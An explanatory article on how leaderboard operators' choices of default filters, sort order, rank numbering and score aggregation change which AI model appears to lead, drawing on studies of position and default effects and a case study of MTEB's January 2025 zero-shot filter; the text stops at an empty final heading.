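# How default filters, sorting and display choices on AI leaderboards change which models appear to lead

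## How a leaderboard page turns stored results into a ranking

An AI leaderboard is a public table or chart that ranks AI models or systems by score. The score usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. On some leaderboards it comes from people, who read two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. In *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024) counted 1,045 leaderboards just for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots.

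People mostly use leaderboards to choose a model. The *Leaderboards documentation* from Hugging Face, which hosts many leaderboards, describes them as a common way to find the best model for a specific use. *More than Marketing?* (2024), an interview study with practitioners, also lists monitoring a model's performance and informing policy among the uses of benchmark results. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) reports interviews with 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers. Even the technically proficient interviewees found existing leaderboards hard to navigate and filter. The interviewees also said that raw scores would incline them to choose the highest-scoring model over others that might do as well in practice. Because they were predicting their own behavior, this is weaker evidence than a record of what they chose. But if the tendency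 holds more widely, whoever decides which model appears first has considerable influence over which model gets used.

### From stored results to rows

The operator (the organisation that runs the leaderboard) decides how the page uses the stored results. The steps to produce the ranking are choosing the entries, filtering them, choosing a score, sorting by it, numbering the rows, dealing with ties and cutting the list to length. Some sites use a different order or skip a step.

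An entry is one row of the table: a model together with the settings, tools and version behind its result. One model can therefore have several entries. Many operators run no tests themselves. In Zhao and colleagues' collection, 62% of leaderboards used results that others had produced, often from research papers, while 41% tested models centrally on a benchmark (some did both). Operators also set conditions for entry. For *HELM Arabic* (2025), a leaderboard of Arabic-language tasks, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) switched off the "thinking" mode in which some models reason at length before they answer. It left out every model whose thinking mode it could not switch off, however well that model handled Arabic. The table therefore ranks models on how well they answer without extended reasoning.

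A filter shows some entries and hides the rest without deleting them. Filters often make a comparison fairer. Hugging Face advises readers to compare models of similar size, numerical precision and type, since bigger models often perform better but cost more to run. The default view is what a visitor sees before changing anything. The operator sets it by choosing the columns, the sort order, the score and which filters are already on. A visitor can undo a filter only after noticing it, and it helps to know what the filter does. Zhao and colleagues found that CanAiCode, a programming leaderboard, offered a "best result only" option with no explanation.

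Many leaderboards combine several scores for each entry into one headline number. *BenchScope* (2026) tested how much a ranking built from six benchmarks depends on how the scores are combined. When MMLU-Pro, whose results nearly duplicate those of another benchmark in the set, was removed, the leading model fell to fourth place, although nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. The researchers also drew random weights for the six benchmarks 10,000 times. A different model led in 38% of the draws, and 23 models reached first place at least once. When the weights stayed close to equal, the leader changed in 12% of the draws.

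A leaderboard's ranking depends on which column someone chooses to sort by. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy, response time and answer length for three older models on a test of formal logic. A table of these results would put GPT-4 first if sorted by accuracy (0.65), Qwen1.5 first if sorted by response time (0.32 seconds), and GPT-3.5 first if sorted by answer length with the shortest on top.

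The page then numbers the rows, which requires a rule for ties. Two entries tied for first can share the number, and the next entry is then second on some sites and third on others. A site can also break the tie by date or name, which puts one of two equal models on top for a reason unrelated to performance. The scoring method affects how often ties occur. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) re-ranked the 30 systems on GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, by several rules. A plain average produced almost no ties, whereas a rule that counts only how many tasks a system wins left most of the systems tied.

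Last, the page may show only the top of the list. When Zhao and colleagues examined the OPUS-MT Dashboard for machine translation, it displayed at most 50 records for any benchmark, so visitors could not reach most of its results.

### Hidden, removed and unpublished results

A result can be missing from a leaderboard page because it is hidden, removed or unpublished. A hidden result is still stored, and the reader can bring it back by changing a filter. A removed result was on the leaderboard but has been taken down, so the reader needs an archived copy or someone who remembers it. An unpublished result never appeared. If a developer tests ten versions of a model and submits only the best one, the other nine results stay unpublished, and the page doesn't show that they exist.

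A software fault can make filtered models look as if they have been removed. When Zhao and colleagues applied filters on the LLM Safety Leaderboard, several models disappeared, including Claude 2.0, and they did not return when the filters were switched off. The operator had not deleted them, but visitors had to reload the page to see them again.

### Fixed rank and recomputed rank

Suppose a leaderboard holds six models. Three are closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer or its partners. The other three are open, meaning anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

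| Model | Access | Score | Rank in the full table | Fixed rank, "open only" | Recomputed rank, "open only" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | closed | 81 | 1 | hidden | hidden |
| B | closed | 80 | 2 | hidden | hidden |
| C | open | 78 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | closed | 77 | 4 | hidden | hidden |
| E | open | 74 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| F | open | 70 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

With no filter, A leads. An "open only" filter hides A, B and D, which moves C into the first row. The operator decides whether C keeps its position from the full table, number 3 (a fixed rank), or is ranked again among the visible entries, which makes it number 1 (a recomputed rank).

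Both numbers are correct. The recomputed 1 is C's rank among open models, which may be all that someone limited to open models needs. But a visitor who has not noticed the filter could take C for the best model overall, when two models score higher. A fixed rank guards against this, since a table that starts at 3 plainly has rows missing. However, a list numbered 3, 5, 6 looks broken to someone who only wanted the open models. An operator can also avoid the problem by stating both results in words. When Stanford CRFM announced HELM Arabic, it named the overall leader, Arabic.AI's closed model LLM-X, and separately the best model with open weights, Qwen3 235B.

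The order in which the page filters and cuts the list also affects which models appear. If the page has room for three rows and cuts the list before applying the "open only" filter, only C remains. If it filters first, C, E and F all appear.

### Scores that depend on who else is on the list

In the table above, filtering changes positions but not scores. C has 78 points whether or not A is shown. Some leaderboards use scores that can change when other models are filtered out.

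One way to turn task results into a ranking is the Borda count, a voting method from the eighteenth century. Each task acts as a voter that ranks the models. With *n* models, the best on a task gets *n* − 1 points, the next gets *n* − 2, and so on down to 0 for the worst. The leaderboard then ranks the models by their total points across all tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) names MTEB, a leaderboard for models that turn text into numerical vectors, as the most notable user of the method.

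Take three new models, again called A, B and C, and five tasks. Three tasks put them in the order A, B, C. The other two put them in the order B, C, A. With 2, 1 and 0 points to give:

- A gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6 points.
- B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points.
- C gets 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 points.

B wins by 7 to 6, and C is far behind. With C hidden, the better model on each task gets 1 point and the other gets 0. A is better on three tasks and B on two, so A now wins by 3 to 2, even though neither model's results have changed. The order changes because C had ranked between B and A on the two tasks B won, which made B's lead on each of them two points instead of one. C came last on the other three tasks, so A's lead over B on each was one point with or without C.

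The order reverses only if the page recounts the totals without C. If it keeps the stored totals of 7 and 6 and only hides C, B stays on top.

A plain average cannot behave like this. Suppose that on each of the three tasks A scores 70, B 60 and C 50, and that on each of the other two B scores 80, C 70 and A 60. These scores fit the orders above. The averages are 68 for B, 66 for A and 58 for C, and B still leads A by 68 to 66 after C has gone. Each model's average uses only its own results, so hiding rows can never reorder the rows that stay. (This assumes that the page keeps the same tasks in the average and does not rescale the scores to fit the models on display.)

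Operators still have reasons to accept this instability. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) explain why their general-purpose leaderboard used the mean win rate, which is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over tasks. They considered it dubious to average scores that measure different things, and a win rate makes sense whatever units the scores use. They also stated its drawback, which is that it "depends on the full set of models in the comparison set". When no two models tie on a task, the mean win rate and the Borda count always produce the same order. In the example above, B's win rate is 70% with C present and 40% without it, while A's is 60% in both cases.

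The effect also occurs in real tables. Rofin and colleagues started with two randomly chosen systems, added others one at a time, and counted how often a newcomer changed the order of those already there. They repeated this 50 times. The existing order never changed under a plain average, but under the Borda count it changed about 8 times on average as the GLUE table grew to 30 systems, and about 5 times as the table for SuperGLUE, its harder successor, grew to 22.

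In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on a set of high-school history questions by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and answer length. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude 3 Opus. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus by one place on speed without changing GPT-3.5's place. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects. Averaging only three rankings leaves small gaps between models, so the order would probably change less easily on a leaderboard with dozens of tasks.

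The Borda count lacks a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives in social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences into decisions. This property requires the order of A and B to depend only on how the voters rank A against B. Pairwise majority, which puts A above B if A does better on more tasks, meets this condition, but it can fail to produce a ranking because its results can form a cycle. In the formal-logic figures above, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two measures out of three, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no method that works from rankings alone and must handle every possible combination of them can satisfy independence together with a few other modest requirements.

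### Scores from votes, and their margins of error

Leaderboards that collect votes need a way to turn thousands of wins and losses into one number per model. The best-known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, where people compare two anonymous answers. It first used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' scores after every game. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* explains that Elo suits AI models poorly because a model's skill, unlike a chess player's, stays the same between releases, and because the results depend heavily on settings that somebody has to choose. Arena changed to the Bradley-Terry model in December 2023.

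The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model that gives each competitor one strength score and derives the chance of a win from the difference between two scores. On the scale that Elo ratings use, the probability that model *i* beats model *j* is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are their scores. The software looks for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable, taking all the votes at once. Equal scores mean a 50% chance each. A lead of 30 points means a win rate of about 54%, a lead of 100 points about 64%, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. So a gap that looks large on the page can stand for a slight preference. Only differences count, and adding 100 points to every model would change nothing. The scores come out of one joint calculation, so taking a model's votes out of the data can shift the scores of the models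 that remain, which hiding its row does not do.

Any such score is an estimate, and so is a benchmark score if its questions are a sample of the questions one cares about. A confidence interval is a range of values for the score that is compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. At that level, if researchers repeated the whole test many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Suppose the six-model leaderboard above used 500 questions and its scores are percentages of correct answers. The standard formula gives model A, which scored 81, an interval of about 77.6 to 84.4, and model B, which scored 80, an interval of about 76.5 to 83.5. These intervals overlap almost completely, and a new set of questions could easily put B first. Because both models answered the same questions, comparing their results question by question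 can sometimes distinguish them when these intervals do not.

Some operators build this uncertainty into the rank number. In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* gave rank 1 to both Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1451 points, and a version of Claude Opus 4.1, with 1446. By the formula, a 5-point lead corresponds to a 50.7% win rate. Researchers also directly compute the range of ranks a model could plausibly hold. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) did so for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software. Two models tied for positions 9 and 10, and each could plausibly rank anywhere from 5 to 21.

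## Experiments on how people use defaults and ranked lists

A leaderboard's default view can influence readers because they may pay less attention to entries further down the page, take a high position as a sign of quality, and leave the filters and sort order unchanged. Researchers have measured these effects with hotels, search results, academic papers and pension plans, so similar effects are likely on AI leaderboards, but their sizes could be quite different.

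### Attention and position

People choose items near the top of a list more often, but that may be because the better items are there. To measure the effect of position alone, researchers need lists whose order is unrelated to quality.

*The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) analyzes hotel searches on the travel site Expedia. Between November 2012 and June 2013, Expedia showed some customers its usual hotel ranking and others the hotels in random order. The data cover 166,036 searches, just under a third of them in random order. In the random lists, customers clicked on the average hotel about 4% of the time. After allowing for price, star rating and other features, hotels in the first five places were about 6 percentage points more likely to be clicked than those in 21st place or below. For places 16 to 20, the advantage was less than 1 percentage point.

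When hotels were listed in random order, a hotel's position had no measurable effect on whether customers who clicked on it went on to book it. In Expedia's usual ranking, customers who clicked on a hotel were more likely to book it if it was higher on the list, because Expedia had put the more suitable hotels there. A researcher with data from only the usual ranking would have mistaken some of that effect of quality for an effect of position. The data include only searches with at least one click, so they exclude customers who looked at the list and left without clicking.

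Experts respond to position too. Every Monday the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, emails a list of new papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. In the period studied, the order depended on when staff finished processing each paper, which made it effectively random. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, found that being listed first increased a paper's views by 33%, downloads by about 30% and citations by 27%. The citation result is the most telling because economists decide what to cite well after reading the email and have professional reasons to choose carefully. The last paper on the list also got extra views and downloads.

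Novarese and Wilson (2013), in *Being in the Right Place*, studied 577 email lists of new economics papers, which usually put the most relevant papers near the top, and shuffled some of the lists without telling subscribers. In the unshuffled lists, the top paper got 44% more downloads than it would have if position made no difference. In the shuffled lists it still got 28% more, so most of the advantage remained when the order was random. However, the advantage disappeared in short lists once they were shuffled. The average list had about 12 papers, so a leaderboard with hundreds of rows is more like the long lists.

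### Position as a sign of quality

Readers might also choose items near the top because they trust whoever made the list. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) tested this by tracking college students' eye movements during ten search tasks. One group saw Google's ten results in the normal order, another saw the top two swapped, and a third saw the whole list reversed. The students strongly favoured higher results even when the descriptions under the links were less relevant. The researchers concluded that the students trusted Google's ranking.

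*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, 2018) repeated the experiment with 25 students at a German university and got a different result. Position still had more influence than relevance on where the students looked, but relevance determined what they clicked. Students spent 37.6 seconds on the results page with the reversed list and 16.5 seconds with the normal one, so the reversed order mainly slowed them down. However, each group had only about eight students, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of position on clicks. *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (Guan and Cutrell, 2007) found that people searched for longer and also failed more often when the result they needed was low on the page.

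Even when people click on higher results, trust may not be the reason. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) notes that earlier studies had not tested this directly. In its three online experiments, 3,196 participants evaluated search results about Covid-19. They clicked more often on higher results but did not trust them more.

Ursu separated the two explanations in another way. Expedia sometimes placed an advert in fifth position, which pushed the fifth hotel down to sixth. Customers clicked on that hotel about 2 percentage points less often when this happened. Because the order of the hotels had not changed, Ursu attributed the drop to the effort of looking further down the page. The estimate is imprecise, and its margin of error almost includes an effect of zero. Novarese and Wilson also doubted that trust was the whole explanation, because the last paper on a list got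 more downloads than the one just above it. Readers who took position as a sign of quality should have been least interested in the last paper.

For these lists, the evidence for an effect on attention is stronger than for an effect on trust. AI leaderboards may differ because they show a score and a rank beside each model, and readers have good reason to treat both as signs of quality.

### Rank numbers and the length of the list

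Isaac and Schindler (2014), in *The Top-Ten Effect*, found in six studies that people mentally divide long rankings at round numbers, such as the top 10 and the top 25. Participants gave more credit for a rise from 11th to 10th than for a rise from 10th to 9th.

Isaac (2023), in *The Psychology Of Business School Rankings*, describes the same pattern among people considering business school. Their interest in a school increased more when its rank crossed a round number (for example, from 26 to 24) than when it rose further without crossing one (for example, from 24 to 21). On a leaderboard that recomputes ranks, hiding one of the top ten models moves the 11th into the top ten.

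A filter also shortens the list. Vanderbilt University's *Why Shorter Lists Win* (2026) describes experiments by Jackie Silverman, Uri Barnea and Alice Moon on how people compare ranks from lists of different lengths. People tended to prefer an option ranked 3rd out of 12 to one ranked 6th out of 24, although both are a quarter of the way down. Participants with managerial experience showed the same preference when they chose between job candidates. This is probably because people count the options above and neglect those below. The preference weakened when participants saw percentiles or considered how many others each option outranked.

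If a filter hides the odd-ranked models in a table of 24 and the page recomputes the ranks, the model in 6th place moves up to 3rd of 12. It will probably look better, even though its relative standing is the same.

For a model in first place, a shorter list may be a disadvantage. NYU Shanghai's *Beyond Rankings* reports ten experiments in which people rated an item more highly when it held the same rank on a longer list. In one, a bakery sold more of its No. 1 pastry when the best-seller list was longer. This is compatible with the Vanderbilt result, because Silverman and her co-authors changed the rank number while keeping the relative standing the same, and the bakery changed only how many pastries the list showed. So the developer of a model in sixth place would still benefit from a filter that hides some of the models above it.

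### Leaving settings alone

A default is an option that applies unless people change it. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who took it by an average of 27 percentage points. Across all 58 sets, the effect was 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83.

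The results varied widely. Defaults had a statistically significant positive effect in 46 sets, no significant effect in ten and a negative effect in two. They worked better for consumer choices than for environmental ones. They also worked better when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. Visitors could see a leaderboard's default view either way, because the operator chose it and it is already on screen when they arrive.

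An average like this can be too high if researchers mostly publish their successes. When Jachimowicz and colleagues corrected for studies that seemed to be missing, the estimate rose from 0.68 to 0.80 because those studies had large effects. They advised caution because one of their checks is unreliable when results vary so much. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) notes that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects, which is a reason not to expect 27 points in a new setting.

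Another reason for caution is that the default in these studies was the decision itself, such as joining a pension plan, whereas a leaderboard's default view determines only what visitors see before they decide. Ursu's second dataset is a closer match. It covers searches for Manhattan hotels on a travel site similar to Expedia, where visitors could sort and filter the results. Only 34% of customers sorted or filtered, and in 67% of searches customers considered only the first page. Some of those who did not use the controls may have been satisfied with the default order, so these figures do not measure how many people overlooked them.

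### How researchers say they use AI leaderboards

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they choose AI models. Five were PhD students, two were postdoctoral researchers and one was a master's student. Three worked on natural language processing (the field that develops language models), two on human-computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another area. The team recruited them through the University of Waterloo and referrals, and interviewed each for 30 to 45 minutes. One team member then labelled the transcripts by topic and grouped the labels into themes. Participants could correct a written summary of their interview.

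All eight participants said they distrusted leaderboard rankings. The paper's main finding is that they used the rankings anyway, as a rough guide. One called a ranking "a prior to somehow limit my search space", meaning a starting guess that narrows down which models to consider. But five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and by the paper's own tally, only three used one to narrow their options. So the evidence that people rely on rankings they distrust comes mainly from a few participants.

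Other influences seemed to matter more. Seven of the eight participants said they chose models mainly on peers' recommendations, and one put the share at 90%. Seven also relied heavily on trying models themselves. All three language-processing researchers said that reviewers of their papers expected comparisons with the best models available, so rankings could affect their work even if they didn't believe them. When asked what leaderboards lacked, seven participants wanted to see what each model costs.

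These counts come from eight participants, so they are weak evidence about researchers in general. They also reflect what participants believed about their own decisions, which may differ from their actual reasons. The economists who cited first-listed papers more often, for example, probably did not think list position had influenced them.

### Whether expertise protects readers

People who choose AI models professionally are somewhat better protected from the influence of list position than hotel customers. They can test several models on their own data before choosing one, and they have reason to, because a bad choice can affect a whole project. On Expedia, position stopped mattering once customers had opened a hotel's page and read the details, and testing a model provides much more information than reading a page. Professionals may also change the filters to match fixed requirements,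 such as a budget or a need for open weights.

However, testing helps only with the models that people decide to test. Suppose a team could use any model on the six-model leaderboard described earlier but tests only the first three it sees. With no filter, the team tests A, B and C. If the page opens with the "open only" filter on, the team tests C, E and F. If its tests agree with the leaderboard, it will then choose C, even though A, which it never tested, scores three points more.

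The effect could be larger for AI models than for hotels. Most travellers understand a price or a star rating, but one of Sadeghi and colleagues' participants did not know what it meant to score 68% or 72% on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. A reader who cannot interpret the columns has little basis for choosing a different one to sort by. Participants also tended to reuse a model in later projects if it worked well enough, so an early influence on their choice could last. A colleague's recommendation may have come from a leaderboard, so the default view could affect people who never visited the page.

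### An experiment on a live leaderboard

Sadeghi and colleagues call for controlled experiments on leaderboard design, and for studies that track how seeing a leaderboard affects which model people choose. An operator could do both by randomly assigning visitors to different versions of the same page. Every version would use the same stored results, so nobody would see false information. Three comparisons would separate the effects:

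| What differs between the groups | What stays the same | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a filter is on when the page opens | The results and the controls | How many visitors leave the filter alone, and how this affects their choice |
| Whether a notice between two rows pushes the lower models down the page | The order, scores and rank numbers | The effect of position on attention |
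| Whether the filtered page shows fixed or recomputed ranks | The visible models and their order | The effect of the rank number |

The notice would work like the advert on Expedia, moving models down without making them look worse.

Experiments should mainly measure which model visitors go on to use, since clicks would show only what caught their attention. A site that also hosts the models could record this for visitors who agree to take part. Other sites could give visitors a task and ask which model they would use for it. Asking which model scores highest overall would also show how many visitors mistook a filtered list for the full one.

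The number of visitors needed depends on the size of the effect. If a share $p_1$ of one group and $p_2$ of the other choose a particular model, the number needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

If the filter raised the model's share from 20% to 25%, the experiment would need about 1,100 visitors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 20% to 30%, about 290 in each group would be enough.

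To find out whether expertise helps, the researchers could recruit people who choose models for their job and let half of them test models before deciding. They should record which models each person tests as well as the final choice. If the default view changes the final choice only among people who cannot test, testing protects people from its influence. But if the default view also changes which models people test, it could still keep the best model off their shortlists.

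## MTEB: a default filter based on training data

In January 2025 the maintainers of MTEB, a widely used leaderboard for text-embedding models, added a default filter to show visitors models that did well without training on the benchmark's own datasets. The filter hid strong models whose developers had disclosed such training but kept models whose developers had disclosed nothing. The maintainers replaced it after users objected.

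### What MTEB ranks

A text-embedding model turns text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A search engine can use such a model to convert all its documents in advance, then convert each query and return the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. This way, it can find a relevant document even if the document shares no words with the query.

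Muennighoff and colleagues launched the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) in 2022 to test embedding models on more than search, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing MTEB v2* (2025). The other tasks include classification (assigning texts to given categories), clustering (grouping similar texts) and reranking (putting a short list of search results into a better order). *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 170 people have contributed to the benchmark.

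### Why training on the benchmark's data inflates scores

Many public datasets have a training split and a test split, and MTEB scores models on the test split. Training on the training split is common in machine learning and is not cheating in the usual sense, because that split does not include the test questions. But both splits come from the same source, so training on one prepares a model unusually well for the other.

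Hugging Face's *MTEB*, the post that launched the leaderboard, uses the Banking77 dataset as its example. The dataset contains bank customers' questions, sorted into 77 categories. A model that trains on it learns to distinguish questions about a lost card from questions about a card that has not arrived, which is what the test checks. This training does little to help a hospital or law firm search its own files, but it still raises the model's average on MTEB, and a visitor will probably read the higher average as better performance in general.

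Chung and colleagues plotted models' average scores on the older English version of MTEB against the share of its datasets they had not trained on. The highest-ranking models had trained on benchmark tasks. The plot cannot show how much this helped them, since the developers with the best methods may also use the most training data. A better test is to run the same models on data none of them trained on.

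### The zero-shot score

A zero-shot test is a test on a task that the model has not trained for. MTEB's maintainers give each model a zero-shot score, which is the share of a benchmark's datasets that the model did not train on:

$$z = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{train}}$ is the number of the benchmark's datasets that the model trained on, and $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of datasets in the benchmark. If a model trained on two of a benchmark's 41 datasets, its score is 1 − 2/41, or 95.1%. That is close to the 95% that Chung and colleagues report for e5-mistral-7b-instruct on the second version of the English benchmark. They took the model's strong results across the whole benchmark as a sign that it also performs well on unfamiliar tasks.

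The score is a coarse estimate, as they say. It gives every dataset the same weight, regardless of how much training on it helped. It also doesn't distinguish between training on a dataset's training split and training on its test questions, which is much worse. It only covers the datasets that developers disclose.

The more of a benchmark's datasets a model has trained on, the more its average score can rise. If training on a dataset raises a model's result on it by 10 points, then on a benchmark of 41 datasets, training on two would add about 0.5 points to the model's average, and training on 20 would add about 4.9. A filter that requires a zero-shot score of 100% would hide both models.

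A footnote in Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) defines the zero-shot score in reverse, as the share of the test data that the developer says the model did train on. By that definition, e5-mistral-7b-instruct would score 5%. The footnote is probably a mistake, because the post's main text recommends models with a higher zero-shot score.

### The debate of January 2025

The filter started on GitHub, where MTEB's developers publicly discuss code changes. In *Zero shot*, x-tabdeveloping (2025) proposed a button that would show only zero-shot models, with an error message if none were left. The discussion was mostly about models whose training data is secret, such as OpenAI's. Nobody outside the company could tell whether those models were zero-shot.

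Kenneth Enevoldsen, an MTEB maintainer, described three options. A strict filter would show only models whose training data was known and included none of the benchmark's datasets. A soft filter would also show models with unknown training data, marked with a warning symbol. The third option was to show every model and mark the doubtful ones with symbols.

| What the developer has said about training data | Strict filter | Soft filter | No filter |
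|---|---|---|---|
| Used none of the benchmark's datasets | shown | shown | shown |
| Used some of the benchmark's datasets | hidden | hidden | shown |
| Nothing | hidden | shown with a warning | shown with a warning |

A contributor with the username orionw argued for the strict filter. According to orionw, companies felt they had to top the default view and would keep training on the benchmark as long as it helped them get there. If the default view showed only zero-shot models, companies would have to build such models to compete. Because so many people used the leaderboard, orionw saw this as a chance to change how the whole field trained its models. orionw also thought that even displaying models with secret training data would encourage developers to keep it secret.

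Enevoldsen worried that a strict filter would leave most of the tables too empty. Visitors who couldn't find the model they wanted would switch to the unfiltered view, making the filter useless. Or they might leave altogether, and "we have no influence if people simply go to another leaderboard", he said. He also wanted the site to remain attractive to commercial developers. He thought the models with secret data were often good, and would happily recommend Cohere's or OpenAI's to a friend, but probably not a model that had trained on the benchmark's training sets. But he was not firmly against the strict filter, and said at one point that he could accept it as the default if the table had a column of clear symbols.

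Both arguments depend on how visitors would react to missing models. Orionw's plan works only if most people leave the filter on, since otherwise companies have no reason to care who leads the filtered table. Enevoldsen feared that many would turn it off or go elsewhere. The research on defaults described earlier gives orionw's assumption some support, but those experiments did not test what people do when a familiar model is missing. Neither side had figures for MTEB's visitors.

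Orionw also suggested a compromise in which a company could state that it had not trained on MTEB's datasets, without revealing which datasets it had used. Enevoldsen thought companies might find it easier to list the datasets they had avoided than the ones they had used, but he noted that readers could still guess that a company had trained on the datasets missing from its list.

lukemerrick, a developer of the Arctic Embed models, was frustrated that some of the leading search models had been trained on nearly half of the benchmark's datasets, because nobody could tell whether their scores reflected better search ability or just that training. His team had looked into this and found that some rival models did well on MIRACL, a multilingual search test, but were much less competitive on CLEF, a little-known test that their developers had not used for training. This is more direct evidence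 of inflated scores than the plot in Chung and colleagues' paper, although it comes from a competitor.

x-tabdeveloping built all three options and made the soft filter the default. Orionw still preferred the strict one, and the group agreed to discuss the default separately. Enevoldsen merged the change into MTEB's code on 8 January 2025, after about two days of discussion.

### How the filter penalised disclosure

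Chung and colleagues report that the first default view showed only models with a zero-shot score of 100% or unknown training data. Users objected that this view hid strong models because their developers had been honest about their training data. The rule would have hidden e5-mistral-7b-instruct, which the maintainers cite as an example of a model that generalises well.

Three invented models show how this changes the leader. All three ran on a benchmark of 41 datasets.

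| Model | Benchmark datasets it trained on | Training data disclosed | Average score | Place with no filter | Place with the soft filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | yes | 72 | 1 | hidden |
| Q | 20 | no | 71 | 2 | 1 |
| R | 0 | yes | 66 | 3 | 2 |

Model Q leads the default view, although Model P scored higher and trained on a tenth as many of the benchmark's datasets. P would have ranked first if its developer had not disclosed that training data. A developer who has used any of the benchmark's data and wants a model to appear in the default view is therefore better off not disclosing it. If a developer has used none of the data, the model stays visible either way, and disclosing this only removes a warning symbol.

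The strict filter would show only R. Because it also hides models whose training data is unknown, P's developer would gain nothing by not disclosing its training data, which is the advantage orionw saw in the filter. However, a visitor would see neither of the two highest-scoring models, even though P's small amount of relevant training could account for only a fraction of its six-point lead over R, if the 10-point assumption above is roughly right.

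A strict filter also gives developers a reason to lie about their training data. The maintainers can check a reported score by rerunning the model, and they often do. For example, the BGE models scored far worse in MTEB's own runs than their developers had reported, until the maintainers added support for the short prefixes that those models expect before each text. Rerunning a closed model cannot establish what it was trained on, so a false claim to have used none of the benchmark's data would be hard to expose, and it would get the model past either filter.

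The soft filter also made the default view depend on how many models' training data the maintainers had recorded, because models counted as unknown until then. The original change added records for 24 models. Over the next two weeks contributors added many more, including records for models from Google, Cohere and Nvidia. Whenever a new record listed one of a benchmark's datasets, the filter would hide a model it had previously shown, although the model itself had not changed. In the same two weeks the developers also corrected the code's definition of a zero-shot model and fixed a fault in the filter.

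Orionw had warned on 6 January that showing models with secret data "continues to incentivize keeping data hidden". So the maintainers knew of the risk when they chose the soft filter, but they were more worried about an emptier table. Chung and colleagues do not report how many models the filter hid, or whether any developer withheld information because of it. The case is good evidence that the filter hid strong models and that users objected. It is reasonable to infer from the incentives that the filter made developers more secretive, but nobody has measured this.

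The maintainers replaced the filter with what they call a more granular approach, which gives visitors information about training data to help them interpret scores. A percentage does this better than a yes-or-no filter because it lets a visitor see that P trained on two datasets and decide whether that matters. Q has no percentage, so the visitor has to decide how much to trust a model with unknown training data.

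### What the default view shows now

Chung and colleagues do not say which zero-shot setting became the default after the reversal, but they describe the rest of the default view in 2025. The page opened on the multilingual benchmark, and visitors had to switch to see any other, such as the English one. It ranked models by Borda count. If the site recounted the points without the hidden models, a filter could reverse the order of the remaining ones, as in the earlier example.

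The paper does not specify whether the site recounts the points after filtering, but a visitor can get a good idea by switching on a filter that hides the leading models. If the first remaining model becomes number 1, the site has recomputed the ranks. If two of the remaining models also swap places, it has recounted the points.

Even without a filter, the choice of benchmark can stop a leading model from appearing to lead. In *Why is MTEB unusable after UI upgrade?*, a user called people-search-assistant complained that before a redesign it was easy to see that voyage-3-m-exp was the best model for search. Afterwards the model appeared as an empty row. A maintainer explained that it had no scores on the multilingual benchmark, which visitors were now looking at. Because the model was commercial, somebody had to pay to run the tests, and the team had asked Voyage, the company behind it, for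 credits.

By January 2025 the leaderboard displayed only models for which MTEB had a metadata record, a file with details such as the model's size and licence. A model without one had no row even if its results were in storage, and visitors could not make it appear by changing the zero-shot filter.

Hugging Face rebuilt the site in 2026. According to Futurum Group's *Does the New MTEB Leaderboard Set a New Standard*, visitors can now filter by subject area, language, task and type of data, and can pin models to compare them. The site also shows whether a model was trained on benchmark data or tested zero-shot, and it highlights the best performers in each size bracket. A language model wrote that article and no editor reviewed it, so the details may be unreliable. If they are right, the site now presents separate leaders for each size bracket and still shows the training-data information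 that the old filter used. The article does not cover the default settings or how the site numbers filtered rows.

### Keeping the test data private

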